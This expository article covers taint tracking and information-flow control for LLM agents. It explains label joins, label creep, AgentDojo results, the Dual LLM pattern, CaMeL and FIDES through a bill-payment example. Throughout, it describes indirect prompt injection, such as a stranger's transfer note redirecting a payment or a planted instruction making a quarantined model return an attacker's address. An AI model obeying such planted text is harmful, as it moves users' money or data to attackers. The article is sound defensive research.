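# Taint tracking for LLM agents: one label for the whole context or provenance for each piece of data

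## Agents, prompt injection and taint labels

Taint tracking for LLM agents is a security technique that records where the text an agent reads came from and uses that record to decide which actions the agent may take. A large language model (LLM) only produces text. An *agent* is a program built around such a model that turns some of its output into calls to other software, called *tools*, which send e-mails, move money or run code. Agents read web pages, messages and files that their users did not write, and they act with their users' authority, so a stranger who can get an agent to read a piece of text may be able to influence what it does. Taint tracking attaches a *taint label* to data that records how much trust its origin deserves or who may see it. Ordinary code checks these labels before the agent takes a consequential action. Designs differ mainly in how much text shares a label.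 Some keep one label for everything the model has read, while others keep a separate record for each piece of data.

### The agent loop and how planted text enters it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. The program keeps a history of messages, each with a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the task, *assistant* for the model's own output and *tool* for tool results. On every turn, it sends the model this history and a description of the available tools. The model either replies to the user or requests a tool call with specific arguments. The program parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the history, and this repeats until the model gives a final reply. The model's *context* is all the text it receives when it produces its next output.

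The model only requests a tool call, and the surrounding application decides whether to carry it out. The application can run a taint check at that point, in ordinary code that does not follow instructions written in a web page.

The roles offer much less protection inside the model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the program joins all the messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each role begins and ends. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The same attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, processes both the user's request and a sentence in a retrieved e-mail, so the model may treat that sentence as a request too.

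In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in data that the agent will read, hoping to make it act for the attacker. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker never types into the agent's input box. A survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, lists a related attack, malicious data injection, in which the planted text contains no instruction, only a false value, such as a wrong account number, that the agent then uses in a sensitive operation. A filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect in such text, but a label recording the text's origin still applies.

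Newer models resist injection better, though not completely. Hofer and colleagues tested an automated attack that searches for effective wording. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% against GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. With four independent attempts per case, the success rate against GPT-5 rose to 30%. For an agent that can make payments, a risk of that size is a reason to add a check that does not depend on the model's judgement.

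### A bill and a note

In the running example, a user asks an agent to pay the December electricity bill. The bill, a file the user has checked and saved, lists Alder Energy as the recipient and 120 euros as the amount. While looking through the account, the agent also reads a note attached to an incoming transfer, which anyone with the account number can write. The note names Birch Services as the recipient of the electricity payment. Both texts are now in the context, and the model is about to request `pay(recipient, amount)`.

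Taking dangerous tools away from the agent does not help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools. Paying a bill is one such case, since the legitimate call and the hijacked one differ only in the recipient. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that made the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted data. The filter worked well when the user's task only required reading and the attacker's goal required writing, and it cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It fails when both need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

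The example assumes that the bill is trusted. Many real bills arrive by e-mail from outside, so the correct recipient also comes from an untrusted source. Labels alone cannot settle that case, and somebody has to decide whether the particular bill is reliable enough to pay from.

### Labels and the join

The theory of labels is much older than language models. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Dorothy Denning (1976) wanted to stop secrets from leaking through programs that had legitimate access to them. Access control determines who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Denning therefore gave every stored object, which could be as small as a single program variable, a security class. She then defined a relation between classes, written A → B, which means that information of class A may flow into an object of class B. If the classes are public and secret,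 information may flow from public to secret but not the reverse.

Programs also combine data, so the model needs a rule for the class of a result. Denning writes it as an operator ⊕. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the step is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The operator has to give the *least upper bound* of its inputs, now usually called the *join* and written ⊔. "Upper bound" means that the result is at least as restricted as each input. Without that condition, a program forbidden to copy a into c could get around the ban by setting b to zero and storing a + b in c. "Least" means that the result is no more restricted than the inputs require, so any class that may receive both A and B may also receive their join. Classes with this structure form a *lattice*. Denning shows that, with this structure, a sequence of operations is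 secure whenever each operation is secure by itself, so a monitor can check one step at a time.

Costa and colleagues give a small worked case. Let a confidentiality label be the set of people who may read a document. Users A, B and C may read document x, and users B, C and D may read document y. For a text that contains both,

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

User A is not allowed to read the combined text because A had no right to read y, and neither is user D, who had no right to read x. As more documents go into a text, fewer people are allowed to read it.

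Denning's examples concern secrecy. For prompt injection, *integrity* matters more, meaning whether an untrustworthy party could have shaped the data. The same mathematics covers integrity with the direction reversed, so untrusted data may not flow into a trusted place, although trusted data may flow into an untrusted one. If a text's label is the set of people who could have written it, the join is a union. Combining the two documents above, with their sets now listing possible writers, gives {A, B, C, D}, since any of the four may have contributed. Agents often need to track both secrecy and integrity, so each label becomes a pair. Combining a trusted but secret bill with an untrusted but public web page gives text that is untrusted and secret, the most restrictive of the four combinations.

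Taint labels need at least two levels of trust. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks origins in four, from most to least trusted: trusted constants, user input, tool output and external content. It also keeps a list of the sources that contributed to each value. When values merge, the result takes their combined source lists and the lowest of their trust levels. A value assembled from the bill and the note would carry both origins and the trust level of the note.

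Data can also have an effect without being copied. Denning distinguishes *explicit flow*, in which a statement transfers a value, from *implicit flow*, in which a value decides whether another statement runs. Suppose the agent paid nothing because it read in the note that the bill was already settled. The note would have determined the outcome even though none of its words appeared in any tool call.

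### Sources, sensitive actions and the gate

To apply the lattice to an agent, a designer has to decide where labels start and where they matter. Labels start at *sources*, where data enters. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trusted, and let tools attach labels to the data they return. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, uses three classes of source. User prompts are trusted. Results from audited tools are semi-trusted, because even a reliable tool may pass on something an attacker wrote. Web content and messages from other people's agents are external.

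Labels matter when an agent attempts a *sensitive action*, a tool call with real consequences. Ouyang and Hou include file writes, financial transfers, outgoing web requests and code execution. Before the call runs, a *gate*, a check in ordinary code, compares the labels with a policy and allows or denies the call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. This policy stops the attack in the electricity bill example. The confidentiality policy lets data leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. It does not prevent prompt injection, since planted text could still give the agent a different task, but it limits what the attacker can learn.

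Enforcing these rules strictly would block some things users reasonably want, so practical systems allow deliberate exceptions. *Endorsement* is a decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. When a user looks at an e-mailed bill and confirms the recipient, the user endorses that recipient for that payment. *Declassification* is the equivalent decision for secret data, such as choosing to send a private bank statement to an accountant. Broad exceptions of either kind are risky. In the design by Fan and colleagues, an exception applies only to a named kind of argument and leaves the record of origins intact, so approving a text for one purpose does not approve it for another.

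### Why a model breaks ordinary taint tracking

In a conventional program, a taint tracker can follow data through the program text. When Denning's compiler reaches the statement d := a + b × c, it joins the classes of a, b and c and compares the result with the class of d. A variable that does not appear in the expression can contribute to the value only through implicit flows from conditions, which are also visible in the program text.

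A language model has no such statements. Suppose its context contains the bill and the note, and it outputs "Alder Energy" as the recipient. The same words appear in the bill, which suggests that they came from there, but a string match doesn't show what caused the model to output them. In principle, every token in the context can affect every token of the output. Kim and colleagues list among the basic risks of agents that data can pass from any input to any output, whereas in conventional software, programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate how data moves.

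The cautious response is to assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. Costa and colleagues adopt this rule for model calls, joining the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the input:

label(output) = label(message₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(messageₙ) ⊔ label(tools).

A single label for the whole context never understates the influence of untrusted text, provided the sources are labeled correctly. But when the bill and the note are both in the context, a request to pay Alder Energy and a request to pay Birch Services are both labeled untrusted, and the gate denies both. Over a long session, restrictive labels build up until the gate denies most later actions, which is called *label creep*.

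To do better, a designer has to separate the inputs. One way is to keep untrusted text out of the model's context and hold it in variables, which ordinary code can track much as Denning's compiler does. Kim and colleagues say such designs give deterministic guarantees. Another way is to let the model read everything and estimate afterwards which inputs mattered, either by rerunning the model without a given input or by asking a model to inspect the session record. An estimate may be good enough for many purposes, but a gate that relies on it can make the wrong decision when the estimate is wrong.

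### Where a label can sit

Labels can attach to units of very different size:

| Place of the label | What shares one label | In the bill example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole context | Everything the model has read so far | The request, the bill and the note together |
| Message | One entry in the history | The tool result that contains the bill |
| Variable | A value held outside the model's context | The note, stored under a name the model can refer to |
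| Memory entry | One item kept for later sessions | A saved line that gives Alder's account details |
| Field | One part of a structured tool result | The free-text note, apart from the date and sum of the transfer |
| Argument | One value in a proposed tool call | The recipient, apart from the amount |

A system can use several of these at once. Costa and colleagues let a tool label its entire result or any part of it, so the bank's own figures can have a different label from a stranger's free text. Fan and colleagues argue for the last row with the example of a user who wants a web page summarised and e-mailed to a manager. The page has to determine the body of the e-mail but should not affect the address, and a single yes-or-no label on the whole call cannot distinguish the two.

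However, labeling smaller pieces of data does not by itself give better information. If the model has read both the bill and the note before writing the recipient argument, the only safe label for that argument is the join of the labels on everything the model has read, unless some method can establish where the argument came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes influence from support, since a tool result can influence a decision without being a good reason for it. Taint labels track influence, so a payment influenced only by trusted data may still be a mistake.

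### AgentDojo and the measures

Most of the designs discussed in later sections were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: a workspace with e-mail, calendar and files, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent calls tools that read and change the environment's state. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text in places that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an e-mail or a web page, and the text reaches the agent through tool results.

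Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals (240 cases), Slack has 21 and 5 (105), travel has 20 and 7 (140), and banking has 16 and 9 (144), for a total of 629 cases. Ordinary code checks the final state to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

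Papers using later versions of AgentDojo give different totals. Hofer and colleagues report more than 900 combinations. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a derivative listed in the US government's data catalogue, added workspace attacks aimed at mass data theft, which the original project then adopted. Each extra attacker goal in the workspace adds 40 cases, so percentages from different versions are based on slightly different tests.

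The main security measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero, so the measure needs to be read alongside *utility*, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo measures utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without side effects that benefit the attacker. The best models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attacker present, so a defended agent's utility should be compared with that of the same model without the defense.

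A *false denial* occurs when the gate refuses an action that the user wanted and no attacker had steered. This can happen because the label overstated the influence of untrusted text or because the task really did depend on such text. For example, the gate might refuse the payment to Alder Energy because the note is also in the context. AgentDojo does not count false denials separately from the model's own mistakes; both reduce the utility score. Some false denials may not reduce it at all, because a capable model may finish the task in another way that the gate permits.

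The choice of tasks also affects the result. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for agents, uses both AgentDojo and *AgentDyn*, a newer benchmark with longer workflows, plans that change along the way and third-party instructions that help with the user's task. A helpful instruction on a web page gets the same origin label as a planted one, so taint tracking is likely to hurt an agent's performance more on these tasks than on tasks whose every step follows from the user's request.

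## One label for the whole context

The simplest way to apply taint labels to an agent is to keep one label for the entire context and let everything the model writes inherit it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft specify such an agent in pseudocode and use it as the baseline for FIDES, their finer-grained design. The part of the program they call the *planner* chooses whether to query the model, call a tool or finish with a reply. A surrounding loop carries out each choice and contains the gate.

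### How the label spreads

The planner stores the message history together with a single label, the join of the labels on all messages so far. The label normally starts as trusted and public. When a message arrives, the planner appends it to the history and updates the label:

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the new message.

The model's next response inherits this label. If the response is a tool call, the planner copies the label onto the call and each of its arguments, and the gate checks those labels before the tool runs. If the response is a final answer, the user receives it with the same label.

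Tools can also read and write stored data, so the loop labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the stored data the tool may read. It puts the same label on whatever the tool writes. Without this rule, a hijacked model could save an attacker's account number to a file and read it back as trusted data. But once the context is untrusted, the rule also makes every later tool result untrusted, even the contents of a trusted file, because an untrusted request determined which file the tool opened.

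Nothing in the pseudocode ever makes the context's label less restrictive again.

### The electricity bill

Applied to the bill and the note, the procedure runs as follows. Only integrity matters here, so the table leaves out secrecy.

| Step | Event | Label of the new message | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the December electricity bill | Trusted | Trusted |
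| 2 | The model requests the bill file | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The tool returns the bill, which names Alder Energy | Trusted | Trusted |
| 4 | The model requests the recent transfers | Trusted | Trusted |
| 5 | The tool returns the transfers, including the note that names Birch Services | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 6 | The model requests a payment of 120 euros to Alder Energy | Untrusted | Untrusted |
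| 7 | The gate requires a trusted call and denies the payment | | |

In this run, the model correctly took the recipient from the bill and ignored the note. But the gate checks only the label, which would be the same for a payment to Birch Services.

The result depends on the order of events. If the model had requested the payment directly after step 3, the context would still have been trusted and the gate would have allowed the payment. After step 5, the context is untrusted and the gate blocks it. Reading the bill again doesn't help, for the reason given above. It also doesn't help if the user writes "yes, pay Alder Energy", because that message joins a history that is already untrusted. To allow the payment, the system would need a separate approval step outside the label calculation.

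The wording of the note doesn't matter either. Whole-context taint stops a stranger from redirecting money, but it also lets the stranger block the agent's payments for the rest of the session by sending one cent with the message "thanks".

### The low-water-mark rule

Operating-system researchers worked with the same rule long before there were language models. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described several policies for protecting reliable data from unreliable data. The strictest forbids a process, meaning a running program, to read anything less trustworthy than itself. His *low-water-mark* policy lets the process read such data but lowers the integrity of the process when it does:

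integrity of process after reading = min(integrity of process, integrity of data).

From then on the process may modify only objects at or below its new level. The name comes from the mark that water leaves at its lowest point, because the level of the process records the least trustworthy thing it has read. Biba's minimum is the same operation as the join in the agent's label, because the agent's lattice places untrusted data above trusted data. The context corresponds to the process, and sensitive tools correspond to the objects the process may no longer modify.

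An operating system can observe what a process reads and writes, but it doesn't normally follow each value through the computation in between. Similarly, an agent framework can observe a language model's input and output, but not normally which parts of the input influenced the output. Treating the whole process, or the whole context, as one unit avoids the need to trace data through the computation.

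Keeping one label for a whole process caused problems in later systems. LOMAC, a Linux extension that Timothy Fraser presented in 2000, lowered the level of a process when it read low-integrity data, such as data from the network. A program that opened its own file and then read from the network could lose permission to write to that file. Asbestos, a research operating system from 2005, attached labels to processes and updated them as messages arrived. A web server with many users would soon have collected all their restrictions, so the designers let one server process keep a separate, isolated state for each user. Agent designers have since tried much the same thing with separate contexts.

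### Label creep

A short calculation shows how quickly one label for everything can become useless. Suppose an agent reads 20 items in a session, and each has a 5% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. The context stays trusted only if all 20 are trusted, so the probability that it becomes untrusted is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

After 14 reads the chance is slightly above one half, and after 50 it is 92%. If the user wants one sensitive action after each of the 20 reads, the gate will deny about 39% of them on average, although 95% of the items are trusted. These figures are only an illustration, because real reads aren't independent. An agent that opens an inbox full of outside mail will have an untrusted context after the first call.

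Web browsing comes close to that extreme. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where the agent's user wants to post a comment or upvote a post. They treated everything site users had written as untrusted and counted clicking, typing and opening a page as consequential actions. With one label for the whole context, every one of these actions needed human approval, so the agent did about as well as one that has no taint tracking and always asks for approval.

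Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that label creep can make an agent unusable unless there are safe, automated rules for relaxing labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a better arrangement of agents could achieve without such rules. The researchers built a simulation without a language model, in which agents remember everything they have seen and join labels conservatively. Each task is a network of tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and some calls bring a restrictive label into the system. The researchers measured the share of calls that either introduce this label or run under it. This share is only a proxy for lost utility, because a real gate would deny only some of these calls.

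With five tool-using agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the loss, compared with letting agents communicate directly wherever the task required it. This is because an agent picks up the label of any text it passes on. The direct layout had losses too, because a call that needs another call's output must also take on that output's label, however the agents are arranged.

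### A fresh context

One remedy is to start a new context for the sensitive action. In the bill example, the new context could contain the user's request and the bill, but not the transfers. Its label would then be trusted, and the payment would go through.

The new context loses whatever the agent learned in the old one. If the agent passes on a summary, the summary has the untrusted label, so the new context becomes untrusted too. Saving the summary to a file first makes no difference, because the file gets the same label. The remedy therefore works for tasks that can be divided into a part that needs untrusted text and a part that acts without it. It fails if the user says "pay the bill unless the account shows that I have already paid it" and the evidence is in somebody's free-text note.

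If the model in the old context writes the instructions for the new one, an attacker may have shaped them, so they must also carry the untrusted label. Ordinary code can avoid this by building the new context from the user's original message and stored data that is still labeled trusted.

*APPA* (2026) describes a system that opens isolated child branches as needed inside an ordinary single-agent loop. A more permanent solution is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. In the simulation by Gregory and colleagues, increasing the number of tool-using agents from 5 to 20 reduced the share of calls under the restrictive label. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as a single banking agent for all the financial data, reduced it further. But every channel between agents needs monitoring, and if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have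 10 channels and 20 have 190.

### A richer label

The other remedy keeps the single context but replaces the two levels with sets of permitted readers or possible writers. This helps most with secrecy. Under a secret-or-public label, an agent that has read one private document can't send anything to anyone. If the label is a set of readers, the agent may still write to a colleague in that set. Costa and colleagues use reader sets, treating an e-mail's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

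A label that lists the possible writers can sometimes help with integrity. Suppose the note in the bill example came from the user's flatmate, Dana. The context's label would then be {user, Dana} instead of "untrusted", and a policy could let Dana influence payments of up to 50 euros. The 120-euro bill would still need approval. If anybody with the account number could have written the note, the set contains everybody and is no more useful than "untrusted".

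The main drawback is the extra information that the sets require. Somebody has to write a policy for each tool specifying which people may influence it, and the sets have to be accurate. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an e-mail may have reached more people than its address lines show. Richer sets also don't stop label creep, because the possible writers multiply over a session and the permitted readers dwindle until only the user is left. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point label explosion, where every piece of data carries the label "everything" and tracking is no longer useful. The paper suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, but that would first require a way to measure this in a language model.

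A person can also lift a restriction by endorsing text before it enters the context. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless e-mail that lists ten tasks, each of which requires a sensitive call. If the user endorses the e-mail, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks after one question. If the e-mail enters as untrusted, the agent has to ask ten times, and Kolluri and colleagues point out that people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without thinking. However, if the user endorses an e-mail and overlooks a planted instruction, that instruction will also count as trusted.

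### How Costa and colleagues tested it

AgentDojo supplies tasks and attacks but no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark uses it. If any attack appears in the body of an e-mail, for example, the body of every e-mail is untrusted. They chose not to make finer distinctions, such as trusting sender addresses that a mail server has authenticated, because they wanted a clear baseline. Their rule ensures that every attack in the test is labeled as untrusted, an advantage no real deployment has, but a great deal of harmless text is too.

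They assigned the tools that change something or send data to three policies:

| Policy | Condition for running the call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The context is trusted | Sending money, changing a password, deleting a file, booking a hotel, inviting someone to Slack |
| Flexible | The context is trusted, or every recipient may read the data and the message has no untrusted link | Sending e-mail, posting in Slack, creating a calendar event |
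| Combined | The context is trusted and every recipient may read the data | Adding participants to a calendar event |

The ban on untrusted links blocks one way of leaking data, since a web address can carry secrets to the server it points to. Replies to the user do not pass through any gate. When the gate blocks a call, the model is notified and may continue with the task.

The researchers tested security on a version of AgentDojo with 36 attacker goals instead of the original 27. In their attack, the planted text names the tools to call, which assumes that the attacker knows which tools the agent has. They used GPT-4o and averaged the figures over five runs.

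### What the gate stopped

The basic planner carried out 152 real injections with the gate off (60 in Slack, 48 in banking, 33 in the workspace and 11 in travel) and none with it on. AgentDojo's tool filter still allowed 20.

AgentDojo's checks still reported some successful attacks with the gate on, 11 in travel and 7 in Slack. (The paper gives a total of 20, although these counts add up to 18.) Costa and colleagues inspected the reported successes by hand and found reasons to discount them. One Slack check tests only whether the agent requested a call, so it counts an attack as successful even when the gate stopped the call. In other cases the policy permits the attacker's goal, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing.

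The third reason is more debatable. One travel attack makes the agent tell the user that a place the attacker chose is gorgeous and worth a visit. This changes no tool call and reveals no secret, so the gate isn't meant to prevent it, but the user still receives bad advice. Costa and colleagues note that the reply carries an untrusted label, which an application could show to the user. The zero therefore means that the agent took no action the policy forbids, and it doesn't cover every effect an attacker might want.

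### What the gate cost

The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that the basic planner completed when there was no attack. It includes a second series with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Environment | GPT-4o, gate off | GPT-4o, gate on | o1, gate off | o1, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
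| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

GPT-4o's rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, fell from about 82% to about 41%. No attacker was involved, so the gate accounts for most of this drop.

Banking and Slack suffered most because their tasks often require the agent to both read untrusted data and use strict tools. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says. The file is untrusted, so after reading it the agent can no longer schedule a payment or change the user's details. In Slack even channel names are untrusted, so listing the channels stops the agent from adding or inviting anyone afterwards. The benchmark is harsher here than the electricity bill example, in which the bill is trusted. Some of the denied actions do depend on untrusted text, so a more precise label would also be untrusted and would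 block them too.

The travel tasks avoided the loss because of their policies. Costa and colleagues explain that many of these tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data reaches the wrong person, and in these tasks none ever does. An agent can read hotel reviews, recommend a hotel and put the trip in the user's calendar without a trusted context, but it would need one to book the hotel. The apparent gain from 70.0 to 73.0 is probably chance, since the ungated travel figure had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and with o1 the gate lowered the score by 7 points. The travel result is therefore weak evidence about whole-context taint itself. It mainly shows that the loss depends on how many tools the policy reserves for trusted contexts.

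Under attack, the gated planner completed 43.4% of the users' tasks in the workspace environment, 66.4% in travel, 37.5% in banking and 9.5% in Slack. The ungated planner completed more of the users' tasks in all four environments, but it also carried out the attackers' goals.

### Repetitions in 2026

Results from Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, suggest that newer models lose only slightly less than GPT-4o and o1, which both date from 2024. They reran the basic planner on AgentDojo with the same policies and newer models, but let every call proceed and counted how many would have needed a person's approval. If a task needs no approvals, the agent could complete it with the gate on and nobody available to approve calls.

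| Model | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed only 5 percentage points more than GPT-4o without help. The first column may be slightly too low for all four models, because the agents never experienced a denial, and an agent that learns of one can sometimes find another way to finish. The second column shows that most of the tasks the gate would have stopped needed just one approval, so whole-context taint may be tolerable for an agent whose user is at hand. It also requires fewer approvals than the usual practice of confirming every consequential action. Over all the tasks it completed, GPT-4o needed 39.4 approvals when the agent asked only about calls that failed the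 label check, compared with 59.4 under the usual practice.

An independent test found a larger loss. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a monitor that records an agent's messages and tool calls and checks each new action against written rules. One rule set reproduces the policy of Costa and colleagues, which forbids consequential calls from any context with untrusted content. They ran it on AgentDojo's GPT-4o agent in five rounds, each with 97 attack-free tasks and 949 attacked cases. Utility without attacks fell from 79.0% to 32.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 1.5%. The attack success rate was 1.0% when they did not count attacks whose calls the monitor had blocked.

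In the three tests of GPT-4o, the gated agent completed between 32% and 41% of its tasks on its own. The similar result for GPT-5 is unsurprising, because the gate's decisions depend on what the agent has read, not on how well the model understood it. A better model could do better by planning around the label, for example by paying the bill before opening the list of transfers. But the basic planner gives the model no information about labels or policies, so it has no basis for choosing that order.

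## Keeping untrusted data out of the context

The basic planner blocks the payment to Alder Energy because the model has read a stranger's note. Another group of designs avoids this by having the agent program store the note in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can still request a tool call that saves or forwards the note, but the context stays trusted because the note's text never enters it.

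### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program, which he calls the controller. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The *quarantined model* reads all the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that planted instructions may take over the quarantined model at any moment. The controller runs the tools, stores their results and passes messages between the two models.

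Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The privileged model requests the e-mail and assigns it to `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the text and stores it without showing it to the privileged model, which then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the e-mail's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

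The summary has to stay hidden too, because instructions planted in an e-mail could make the quarantined model repeat them in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that forwards untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user still sees the summary, which could persuade them to paste private data into an attacker's website.

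Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, pointed out another weakness. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it is following the correct plan.

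*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. A Dual LLM design protects the *control flow* (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the *data flow* (the values that go into those calls). In the electricity bill example, the agent would make exactly one payment, as planned, but might send it to Birch Services.

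### CaMeL

CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, addresses this weakness by tracking where each value came from. (The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning".) Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and translates it into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

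```
bill = read_file("december-bill.txt")
recipient = query_quarantined_llm("Who should be paid?", bill)
amount = query_quarantined_llm("How much is due?", bill)
pay(recipient, amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. Since `recipient` is derived from `bill`, it inherits the bill's tags. Before `pay` runs, the interpreter checks the tags on its arguments against a policy. If the user saved and checked the bill, the recipient is trusted and the payment goes through. If the bill arrived by e-mail, the recipient is untrusted, and the policy can make the agent ask the user first.

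This program never reads the stranger's note, so the note has no effect on it. If another line did read the note, the interpreter would store it in a separate variable with its own tags, and `recipient` would stay trusted. This is close to what Denning's compiler does for ordinary programs, and it is possible here because the model only writes the code and the interpreter runs it. The quarantined calls are still opaque, but each receives only the data the program passes to it.

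The division also allows the quarantined model to be smaller, because extracting a name from a bill is easier than writing a program. The smaller model could run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that hosts the privileged model would never see the bill.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the DeepMind paper on CaMeL, claims that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" but says that prompt injection isn't fully solved. People still have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without checking.

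*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result from an independent test, in which CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent. The comparison is imperfect because CaMeL ran on GPT-5 and the undefended agent ran on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanley and colleagues used the older model for CaMeL because it completed far fewer tasks with the newer one. A better general-purpose model is therefore not necessarily better at writing CaMeL's programs.

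### How FIDES hides and expands data

FIDES, the finer-grained design by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planning model chooses one call at a time rather than writing a whole program in advance. The model sees the results that are safe to show it. FIDES hides less than Willison's pattern because it stores data in a variable only when showing the data would make the context's label more restrictive.

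When a tool returns a result, a function called HIDE compares the result's label with the context's label. If the result's label is more restrictive, HIDE stores the result and its label in a new variable and puts the variable's name in the message history. Otherwise, HIDE applies the same test to each part of the result. A list of bank transfers can therefore reach the model with its dates and amounts visible and only the free text replaced by variable names.

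In the electricity bill example, the run now goes as follows:

| Step | Event | What the planning model sees | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the bill | The request | Trusted |
| 2 | A tool returns the bill | The whole bill | Trusted |
| 3 | A tool returns the recent transfers | Dates, amounts and the name `#transfers_0.note#` | Trusted |
| 4 | The model requests a payment of 120 euros to Alder Energy | Its own request | Trusted |
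| 5 | The gate allows the payment | The confirmation | Trusted |

A function called EXPAND does the reverse. Suppose the user wants to forward the strange note to a flatmate, Dana. The model requests `send_message("Dana", #transfers_0.note#)`, and just before the gate checks the call, EXPAND replaces the variable's name with the stored text and its untrusted label. Only the message is untrusted; the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted. A policy can therefore allow untrusted text in a message while requiring a trusted recipient. The basic planner can't make this distinction because it has only a single label.

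The planning model can also call a tool named `inspect` to read a variable. This adds the stored text to the context, and the context takes on the text's label. If the model inspects the note before paying, the gate denies the payment, just as it did for the basic planner. FIDES therefore still has a single context label, and it relies on the model to inspect variables only when it needs their contents.

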